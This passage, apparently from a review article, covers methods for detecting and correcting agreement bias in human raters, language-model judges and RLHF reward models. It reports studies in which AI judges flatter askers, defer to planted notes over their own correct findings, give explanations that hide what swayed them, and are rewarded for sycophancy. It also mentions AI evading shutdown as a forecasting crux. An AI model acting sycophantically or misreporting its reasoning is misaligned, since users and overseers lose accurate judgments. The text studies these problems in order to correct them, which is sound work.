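The 2001 paper presented the method as new. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had used a similar method with Edwin Locke to resolve a dispute between them.

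Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark have since argued for using the method more widely. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) point out that researchers with the same data can reach opposite conclusions because they make different choices about measurement and analysis. Publishing data and plans makes those choices visible, but doesn't involve an opponent in making them. A similar problem arises when an evaluator who favours leasing writes the scoring criteria alone.

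Isch and colleagues also surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than their usual research, but 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. About 34% said that someone had changed their mind, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that the answer was complicated. No one thought the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough.

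These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and Isch and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of quality and changes of mind. The survey shows that opponents can work together productively, but not that the method produces more accurate judgments than working separately.

### Forecasts of AI risk

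*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether long, structured contact would bring together two camps that disagreed about the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people worried that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100, and 11 who thought this very unlikely. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

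Over eight weeks in 2023, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of policymakers or the public to recent AI developments, so even this small movement did not come entirely from the discussions.

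Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, each camp's summary of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other camp had written. But the organisers didn't ask participants whether they felt understood, and some said unprompted that they didn't feel understood. The port procedure is stricter because each side has to approve the other's restatement.

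The participants also learned which disagreements mattered. Both camps thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for skeptics and 88% for the worried group. They also gave similar probabilities to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% for skeptics and 40% for the worried group. They differed much more on timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly.

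One of the best cruxes that would be resolved by 2030 was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In the invented port example, one traffic check halved the gap in scores, but real disputes may not depend so heavily on a single question that anyone can check.

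Small changes of mind don't necessarily show stubbornness. Someone whose beliefs are consistent can't expect to change them in a particular direction, because their current beliefs should already account for any change they expect. A councillor who is 95% sure that leasing is better can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would lower his confidence to 50%. An evaluator who recruits people with firm views should expect most of them to keep those views, and should judge the collaboration by whether it explains their scores.

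### A public test of two theories

Evaluators who agree on a test beforehand may still disagree about what its results show. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared two accounts of how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory links consciousness to a network's ability to influence itself and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory links it to information being broadcast across the brain, with an important role for the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

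Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but this was generally absent. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, which did not appear either. Some other predictions held up. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the researchers declined to declare a winner and that supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data.

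The public dispute began well before the paper appeared in *Nature*. The researchers presented early results in June 2023. That September, according to ScienceAlert, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling integrated information theory "pseudoscience", apparently in response to the media coverage. In March 2025, critics argued in the comment *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) that the theory's core claims were untestable even in principle. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) assessed the charge and looked for lessons for the field.

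Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested claims about the brain, not either theory's mathematical or computational core, so supporters could revise those claims and keep the core. Similarly, a port rater who favours leasing but loses the argument over traffic may decide that labour costs were his main concern all along. Both sides should therefore record, before the check, how much each possible result would change their scores. The open letter also shows that two camps can't bind outsiders to the terms they have agreed. Residents or shipping companies may reject the comparison if nobody consulted them about the criteria.

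### Costs and failures

The AI-risk project took roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time, if the averages were close to the medians. The consciousness projects require even more, and *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that each takes years and large sums of money to compare a few of the more than two dozen existing theories. A port evaluation would be much smaller, but a developer still couldn't repeat it for thousands of memos. It makes more sense to use it on a few memos that divide raters sharply, then give the resulting criteria to everyone else.

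Language models may reduce some of the work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), models organised the claims in a dispute about how people estimate the number of minority faces in a display, and suggested experiments that the researchers refined. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The researchers did not compare this process with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the models' contribution is unclear. Port evaluators could have a model draft the list of disagreements, provided both sides correct it.

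The choice of representatives can also distort the result. Scholars in the survey by Isch and colleagues advised choosing open-minded opponents, who make cooperation easier but may not represent their side. To check for this, the evaluator can compare the representatives' first scores with those of the wider pool. If opponents of leasing give memo G an average of 7.5 and their two representatives give it 6.6, the choice of representatives has removed nearly half the gap before the collaboration begins.

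Pressure to compromise can affect the criteria as well as the scores. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that when every theory must make a prediction about an experiment, researchers may end up testing something peripheral to the theories. The port raters might similarly agree to score the memo's clarity and sources but leave out public control because they argue about it. They might also settle on a middle score just to finish. To discourage both, the arbiter can require raters to cite a specific finding for every change, and can report the original scores alongside the final ones.

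Even a well-run collaboration can miss an error that both sides make. Before the AI-risk project, the same institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts predicted 2030 and the superforecasters 2035, but a Google DeepMind system reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Any date between the two forecasts would have been at least four years too late. In the port case, both sides could accept 2% growth because neither knows that a neighbouring city is planning a rival terminal. The arbiter should therefore have someone outside both camps review the points they agree on.

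## Checking language-model judges for agreement effects

A developer with thousands of memos to score will usually give most of them to a language-model judge. The judge has no job or vote at stake in the port, but its scores can still favour advice that matches a particular view. That view may come from the transcript, if it shows what the asker thinks; from the judge's instructions, if they contain a hint such as an earlier reviewer's verdict; or from the model's training, which may have inclined it towards one option. Each source needs its own test, since removing one leaves the others in place.

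An extended version of the port equation keeps them apart:

score = quality + d × (0.4 × asker's view + 0.6 × note + 0.3 × judge's leaning)

As before, d is +1 for memo F and −1 for memo G. The asker's view and the note are each coded +1 if they favour leasing, −1 if they oppose it and 0 if absent. The slopes are invented. This judge leans towards leasing (+1).

| What the judge sees besides the memo | Memo F | Memo G |
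|---|---|---|
| No opinion and no note | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| The asker favours leasing | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| The asker opposes leasing | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| A note favours leasing | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| A note opposes leasing | 5.7 | 6.8 |

In the first row, the judge's input contains neither an opinion nor a note, but the judge still ranks F above the better memo, G. An evaluator who only removed opinions and notes from the input would miss this error.

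### Swapping the asker's opinion

To test for the first source, the evaluator keeps the memo fixed and changes only the opinion in the request above it. In the adviser test, each version of the request produced a new memo. Here the judge scores the same memo every time, so any systematic change in the scores comes from the judge. The evaluator otherwise takes the same precautions as before. The slope for the asker's view is half the difference between a memo's two scores. For memo F, it is (6.7 − 5.9) / 2 = 0.4.

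Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran a related test as part of JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark covering 12 biases. They used pairs of answers that people had ranked. For sycophancy, they had a language model rewrite the worse answer to agree with or flatter the user, and remove or tone down such content in the better one. For the "bandwagon" bias, they left the answers unchanged and told the judge that most people preferred the worse one. The table shows how many originally correct verdicts became wrong for seven of the 11 prompted or specially trained judges.

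| Judge | Worse answer agrees with or flatters the user | Majority said to prefer the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2% | 15.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| o4-mini | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Auto-J-13B | 50.3% | 31.6% |

These percentages probably overstate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts change for other reasons. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from a right verdict to a wrong one 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points. An evaluator should therefore count changes in both directions. The sycophancy figures also reflect the effect of rewriting the answers.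 The port test avoids this effect by changing only the request.

### Planting a note

The second test shows the judge a memo with a true note, a false note, or no note. The evaluator plants an error in some copies of the memo, so he knows which notes are true. For example, a note reporting a mistake in the rent calculation is true of the copies with that error and false of the others. He can then see how often false notes mislead the judge and how often true ones help it.

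A false note can sway a judge even when the judge can check the facts for itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and open files. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and the researchers had a separate way of establishing the right answer. Each judge assessed a case three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the case three more times with a one-sentence note claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and the dataset, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts.

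In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the agent, writing that it deferred to the expert. When the note did harm, the two Claude judges usually overrode a correct finding in this way. Three language models compared the runs with and without the note, and classified 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes and 75% of Opus 4.7's as this kind of error. These shares are approximate because Opus 4.7 was one of the three classifiers. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon.

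The Claude judges' verdicts changed more often when they investigated for longer. This doesn't prove that the extra investigation caused the changes, because difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

Telling Sonnet 4.6 in a note that the work had a fault affected its verdicts much more than asking it to check for one. A note that named a reviewer but gave no verdict had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length. Even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work overturned roughly one correct verdict in ten. The instructions for a port judge should therefore list what to check and leave out what an earlier reader concluded.

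Negative notes attached to an answer tend to affect a judge's score more than positive ones. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score answers from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B scored an answer 1.56 points lower on average if a note said most reviewers had found it unhelpful. A note saying most had found it helpful also lowered the score, by nearly half a point. GPT-4.1 was less affected, and across several kinds of cue, negative ones lowered its scores by 0.36 points while positive ones barely changed them.

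If a judge has the same asymmetry, penalising recommendations the asker disagrees with but not rewarding ones the asker agrees with, it can favour memos that recommend nothing. Suppose the judge deducts 1.5 points for an unwelcome recommendation and has no leaning of its own. Averaged over equal numbers of askers on each side, F scores 5.25 and G scores 5.75. The neutral memo H scores 5.8, higher than both, although it is the worst of the three. The evaluator can detect this by including a version in which the asker gives no opinion, where G scores 6.5 and H still scores 5.8.

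### Measuring the judge's own leaning

An evaluator can't swap the judge's own leaning, but he can ask about it. He gives the judge the accounts and the council's goals in a separate session, without any memo, and asks how likely leasing is to turn out better. He repeats the question many times with the options in both orders and converts the average probability p into a stance, 2p − 1, as he did for human raters. The session has to be separate because a judge that can see its earlier answer may treat it as another note.

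The evaluator can't separate a single judge's leaning from the memos' quality using its scores for F and G, just as he can't with a pool of raters who all favour leasing. Running the same model a thousand times doesn't help, because it is still one rater. He needs several models that lean different ways on the port, or many questions on which one model's leaning varies. He then regresses the scores on the agreement between each memo and the judge's stance.

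With many questions, the slope can also mix bias with knowledge, since a capable model will often lean towards the option with the better arguments. Mirrored memos, in which the evaluator swaps the two options' figures, separate bias from knowledge more cleanly. Using different models as adviser and judge is also better, because a single model's leaning would match its own recommendations more often, and any preference for its own writing style would look like agreement.

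The experiments with notes and rewritten answers don't measure how far a model's own political or factual beliefs tilt its scores. The closest evidence comes from the beliefs that Carro and colleagues implanted in their debate judges, but it is weak because those beliefs were more like a planted note than an opinion acquired in training. The evaluator should measure the slope for the judge he plans to use.

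### Why the judge's explanation is not enough

A judge's explanations can leave out what influenced its score, so reading them can't replace these tests, even though it would take less work. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to explanatory questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with a type of author or a date, then swapped the labels. On the explanatory questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second was dated 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was credited to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when those labels were swapped.

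None of the explanations mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, though the prompt asked only for a brief reason. Someone reading them would have found no sign of a 30-point effect. Some of the smaller effects in the study, of 3 to 7 percentage points, could be due to chance, and the date of a factual answer can be relevant to its quality.

Explanations can also mislead when everything in them is true. A judge might search memo G for faults more thoroughly than memo F, much as Edwards and Smith's students did with unwelcome arguments. It would then report real mistakes in G and overlook similar ones in F. To detect this, the evaluator has to pair the same analysis with opposite recommendations and compare what the judge writes about each version. An explicit admission, like the one in the database case, is useful evidence that a note affected the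 verdict, but agreement may have played a part even without one.

An evaluator can also examine an open-weight judge's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. Xu and colleagues trained a simple detector on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to predict when a cue would lower a score. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, the detector ranked a lowered score as more suspect than a fair one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. The researchers trained the detector on surface cues such as reviewers' verdicts, so it might not detect agreement with the model's own beliefs.

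### Changing what the judge sees and how it reasons

The simplest correction is to delete the asker's opinion and any earlier verdict before judging. The first two tests measure how much this helps, because the version without an opinion or note is the corrected one. In the port example, deletion removes the tilts of 0.4 and 0.6 but leaves the 0.3 from the judge's own leaning. Deletion would also prevent a judge from noticing that the adviser had flattered the asker, so checking for sycophancy should be a separate task.

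If an earlier review contains information the judge needs, the evaluator can keep the review and tell the judge not to rely on the review's verdict. Brown and colleagues tried a one-line instruction to this effect with Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction, contrary notes overturned 5% of the judge's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but they also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. The instruction therefore improves accuracy only if the judge is right in more than about 58% of the cases in which a note contradicts it (0.18 / (0.13 + 0.18)). It may work less well in practice, because the researchers knew what sort of note to expect when they wrote it.

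Reasoning before answering helps some judges. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the small model Qwen 3 4B with its reasoning mode on and off. When they added a claim about majority opinion, the model's verdicts were consistent in 91.8% of cases with reasoning and 86.6% without. However, Xu and colleagues found that negative cues affected scores more than positive ones even when judges reasoned step by step.

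The form of the reasoning also matters. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) had five small open-weight models compare pairs of summaries, mostly with equivalent content, under three procedures. In the first, the judge gave only a verdict. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, it wrote notes on those criteria with supporting quotations, locked them, and then scored the summaries from the notes alone.

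The researchers first mislabeled which summary came from a language model, then revealed the true labels. Judges changed about 75 to 85% of their verdicts under the first two procedures, but only 5 to 22% when they had locked their notes. Judges that considered the criteria without locking anything did worst when the researchers padded one summary or made it sound more confident. Locking notes resembles having human raters commit to their scores before they see a memo's recommendation, and it looks promising for the port. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study covered only summaries and reported no confidence intervals.

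An evaluator could also imitate a counterbalanced pool by telling one copy of the judge to support leasing and another to oppose it, then averaging their scores. The assigned beliefs cancel out if both copies follow them equally strongly, but the model's own leaning cancels out only if the assigned belief replaces it. If the assigned belief is added to that leaning instead, the averages remain 6.3 for F and 6.2 for G. Carro and colleagues studied votes and discussions among judges with implanted beliefs, not averaged scores, so their results don't show how well averaging would work. Before relying on it, the evaluator should check that both copies still mark down a memo with a planted error.

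A developer who can retrain the judge can also train it to be less biased. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which a worse answer came with a misleading cue. Across the 12 biases, the share of correct verdicts that the cues overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those examples reduced it only to 20.7%. The test used the same kinds of bias as the training, so the improvement might not extend to others.

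### Multicalibration after judging

The evaluator can also correct a judge's answers afterwards. Suppose the judge compares two memos and gives the probability that people would prefer the first. *Multicalibration* requires these probabilities to be calibrated within each of many groups of cases, such as those where the first memo is longer.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this method to language-model judges. Let f be the judge's probability and Y the human preference (1 for the first answer, 0 for the second). Let g be 1 if a case belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if f falls within a given band, such as 0.6 to 0.8. For every group and band, the method requires

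|E[(Y − f) × g × b]| ≤ α × √E[g × f × (1 − f)]

E is the average over all cases, α sets the tolerance, and the square root scales that tolerance to the random variation expected in the group. An algorithm searches for places where the judge's probabilities are too high or too low and adjusts them.

If the evaluator specifies a group, the average error in each band is at most the right-hand side divided by the share of all cases in that group and band. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare groups. The algorithm can also find groups that nobody specified, using a numerical representation of the two answers. The guarantee then depends on how much information the representation contains about the group or about the judge's errors within it.

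For advice, the evaluator would specify one group of cases in which the first memo matches the asker's view and another in which it matches the judge's own answer, collected separately. Suppose the judge gives memos that match the asker's view a 70% chance of being preferred, but a balanced panel prefers them only 58% of the time. Multicalibration would lower the judge's probability for those memos to about 58%.

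The experiments covered answer position, answer length and whether the judge's own model family had written an answer, but not agreement. Across five datasets, the method reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, without anyone specifying the groups. Specifying them reduced the length error by about another third on average. The judge's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. But the method needs a lot of data. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a dataset with 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one with 709.

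Multicalibration fits the judge to human preferences, including biased ones. In the 80 to 20 port pool, 80% of raters prefer memo F, so a perfectly calibrated judge would give F an 80% chance of winning. The human labels should therefore come from a counterbalanced pool or from scores already adjusted for raters' beliefs. The guarantee also covers only averages over groups, so the judge may still change its verdict on a particular memo when the asker's opinion changes. The evaluator should repeat the swap test on the corrected judge.

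## Correcting reward models trained on tilted ratings

A developer can adjust a judge's scores before anyone relies on them, but once an adviser has been trained on tilted scores, the tilt is harder to remove because it has become part of how the adviser writes. The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters choose between pairs of answers, and the developer fits a *reward model* that predicts their choices by giving each answer a numerical score. The developer then trains the adviser to write answers that score higher.

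### From choices to habits

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If r is the reward, the probability that a rater chooses memo F over memo G is

P(F chosen over G) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(F) − r(G))))

In the 80 to 20 port pool, 80% of raters choose F, although G is better. The formula fits those choices when F's reward exceeds G's by ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. It does not distinguish choices based on quality from choices based on agreement.

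Training raises the average reward but also penalises the adviser for moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × r) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the adviser wrote each of the two memos half the time before training.

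| Strength of training, β | Share of memos that recommend leasing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the adviser reproduces the split among the raters. Above that it exaggerates the split, and memo G almost disappears.

This adviser recommends leasing to everyone. It would become sycophantic if raters' choices depended on the asker's stated view, as they often do when people rate answers to their own questions. Suppose half the askers support leasing, half oppose it, and raters choose the memo that matches the asker's view 80% of the time. The reward for agreeing is then 1.39 higher than for disagreeing. With β = 2, the adviser recommends leasing to 94% of supporters and 6% of opponents.

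Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from a dataset with equal numbers of askers on each side of a question, because raters can favour agreement on both sides. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. Independent raters would share the asker's belief less often, though they might still prefer an answer that sounds supportive.

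### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes a model agree more with an asker's false belief. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. The *mean reward gap* is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by how often the original model would write it. Weak training increases agreement when the gap is positive and reduces it when the gap is negative.

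Under stronger training, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average. Let p be the original share of agreeing answers, and let M be the average of e^(β × r) within each group. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

p × (1 − p) × (M for agreeing − M for correcting) / (M for all answers)

Suppose half of an adviser's memos agree with the asker and half correct the asker. Every correcting memo has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing memos have a reward of 0, but the tenth is so well written that its reward is 4. The agreeing memos' mean reward is therefore 0.4, which is 0.6 below that of the correcting memos, and weak training (β = 0.2) slightly lowers the agreeing share, to 48%. Stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 70%, because it gives much more weight to the few agreeing memos with very high rewards. An evaluator should therefore compare the top scores in each group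 as well as the averages.

Training amplifies the bias little when the original model nearly always gives the same answer, because the factor p × (1 − p) is then small. It is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. A model that knows a fact well may therefore be fairly safe. The bias has more room to grow on a question like the port lease, where a model could plausibly write either memo.

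Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Answers that agreed had a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers also tested *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

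Training on human preferences therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy, since the reward favored the correcting answer on most of these prompts. The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain because Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers, so some of the gap in reward may come from a more encouraging style or a different length.

### A penalty on agreement

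Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty c from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

c = (1 / β) × ln(M for agreeing / M for correcting)

or zero if that number is negative. They prove that, of all the ways to keep agreement at or below its original level, this one changes the trained model least. In the sycophantic port example c is 1.39, which returns the adviser to recommending leasing half the time to each side.

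The proof assumes unlimited rating data, exact optimisation and a detector that reliably identifies agreement. A real detector will make mistakes, and training may favour answers that exploit them, such as ones that endorse the asker's view through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty themselves, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty also uses the original model as its baseline, so it doesn't remove any sycophancy that was there before training.

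The biggest obstacle for the port is that the penalty applies only when the asker's belief is known to be false. Using it on every request would cause a different error. Suppose β is 1, the original model wrote each memo half the time, and training on raters' views of quality alone would lead the adviser to write G 80% of the time. Suppose the reward also includes the agreement bonus of 1.39.

| Correction | Leasing recommended to supporters | Leasing recommended to opponents |
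|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| Separate penalty for each side, capping agreement at 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One penalty for both sides, capping average agreement at 50% | 20% | 20% |

Separate penalties remove the swing, but they also remove the adviser's preference for the better memo, G. The single penalty removes the swing and keeps that preference. It works because, when askers are evenly split between the two sides, an adviser that ignores their views will agree with exactly half of them, whichever memo it favours. Average agreement above 50% is therefore a sign of tailoring, which can be detected without knowing which side is right.

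This adapts a version in which Shapira and colleagues apply a single penalty to all requests containing false beliefs. It requires equal numbers of requests from each side, with the same facts and goals in both. Detection is easier than usual because the detector only has to identify whether a memo recommends leasing.

### Testing the reward model

An evaluator can check a reward model before anyone trains an adviser on it by reusing the swap test for judges, changing only the asker's opinion and comparing rewards instead of scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran this test on five reward models, using multiple-choice questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The table covers only questions on which a model gave the right answer the highest reward when the user expressed no opinion.

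| Reward model | Favoured the wrong answer the user suggested | Favoured the right answer the user suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, abandoned the right answer on 40% of these questions even though the user had suggested it. Agreement can't explain that, but the extra sentence may have disturbed a weak model, so an evaluator should include a version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

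Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activations over answers that agreed with the user and over answers that disagreed, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction representing agreement. They removed the component along that direction from each answer's activations before the model calculated its reward. The same technique had worked well on length bias, cutting the correlation between an answer's length and its reward in DeBERTa from 0.61 to 0.07.

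It worked much less well for agreement. The table shows results for four of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. *Abandonment* is how often a wrong suggestion made the model give up a right answer, and *help* is how often a right suggestion led it to correct a wrong answer.

| Reward model and dataset | Abandonment before and after | Help before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, mixed reasoning tasks | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
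| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, mixed reasoning tasks | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, mixed reasoning tasks | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, school mathematics | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

Abandonment fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations, but help also fell in 18. The correction made the AllenAI model worse in both respects on mathematics, the only combination where abandonment rose significantly. Fein and colleagues conclude that the agreement signal overlaps with signals the models need, so removing it damages those signals too.

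Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model is without suggestions. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on the reasoning tasks, abandonment fell by about 20 points and help fell by about 40. If right and wrong suggestions are equally common and only these two effects count, the correction is worthwhile only when the model would answer more than about two-thirds of questions correctly without a suggestion. Reporting only abandonment would make the correction look like a clear success.

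The port question has no right answer, but the evaluator can still measure how the reward gap between memos F and G depends on who asks. Suppose F's reward is 0.9 higher than G's when a supporter asks and 1.9 lower when an opponent asks. Half the difference between those gaps, (0.9 − (−1.9)) / 2 = 1.4, is the bonus for agreement. The average of the two gaps is −0.5, so G scores 0.5 higher without the bonus.

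To measure help, the evaluator needs a part of the problem with a right answer, such as the yearly rent implied by the operator's offer. The evaluator writes two answers, one with the correct rent and one with a wrong figure, and has the asker suggest each figure in turn. A reward model that ignores the asker will give no bonus for agreement, but it will also miss the councillor's valid corrections.

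### Ways to correct the reward

Besides subtracting a penalty or removing an internal direction, developers can change the reward model's training data, its training objective, or the features it uses.

| Approach | How it works | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual training pairs | Adds comparisons in which agreement doesn't predict the better answer | Matched answers or requests, with trustworthy labels |
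| Invariance penalty | Penalises any change in an answer's reward when only the asker's opinion changes | Requests in two versions, without new ratings |
| Information penalty | Limits how much of the asker's opinion the model's internal representation retains | A way to measure what the representation retains |
| Causal representation | Separates features that determine quality from those that merely accompany it | Data in which the two vary separately, or strong assumptions |
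| Rubric-based reward | Scores named behaviours separately and adds them up with adjustable weights | A rubric and reliable graders |

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used counterfactual pairs to test for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so that both answers shared any side effects of rewriting. The researchers then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as worse.

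Averaged over the five biases, the models disagreed with most human raters in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. General performance stayed about the same. Because these figures combine five biases, they are weak evidence about agreement specifically.

For the port, a developer could show the reward model the same two memos twice, once under a supporter's request and once under an opponent's, and label the same memo as better both times. Whether a memo agreed with the requester would then not help the reward model predict the label. The label should come from a counterbalanced pool, because labels from the 80 to 20 pool would teach the reward model to favour leasing.

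An invariance penalty has the same limitation. The developer adds the following term to the error that training tries to minimise, for each memo:

μ × (reward when a supporter asks − reward when an opponent asks)²

If μ is large enough, the asker's opinion stops affecting the reward. But if 80% of raters still choose F, the reward gap in F's favour is still 1.39, and the adviser learns to recommend leasing to everyone. An information penalty wouldn't remove this tilt either, because the raters' preference for leasing doesn't depend on the asker. A causal method might, but only if the data include some way to distinguish that preference from quality.

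### Rubrics with a penalty for sycophancy

When a reward is made of separate, named parts, the developer can see whether agreement raises it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) made a rubric of 329 items from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave, and used 89 of the items. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate answers on the rubric and ranked the answers. The researchers then found the weights on the rubric items that best predicted each model's rankings.

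A grader can't recognise sycophancy from a single answer, since agreement may be sincere. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the grader compare each answer with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and score how much the substance differed. This is close to the port swing test, but the score is part of the reward.

The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, so the reward favoured sycophantic answers even though the document discourages them. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model could contain the same incentive without anyone noticing.

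The researchers then changed the weight to penalise sycophancy, selected the highest-scoring answers and trained each model on them. They tested the models by asking them to rate a text from one to five after the user said he liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

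Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the graders made mistakes. Gaebler and colleagues also selected from a fixed set of answers, so the models could not learn to produce new answers that fool the grader, as they could under full reinforcement learning.

A second experiment suggests that rubrics may also help when the ratings are lopsided. The researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the models trained with them, while rubric-based rewards passed on little. The rubric had an item for whether a response treated people differently by gender, but none for which gender it favoured, so the reward had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

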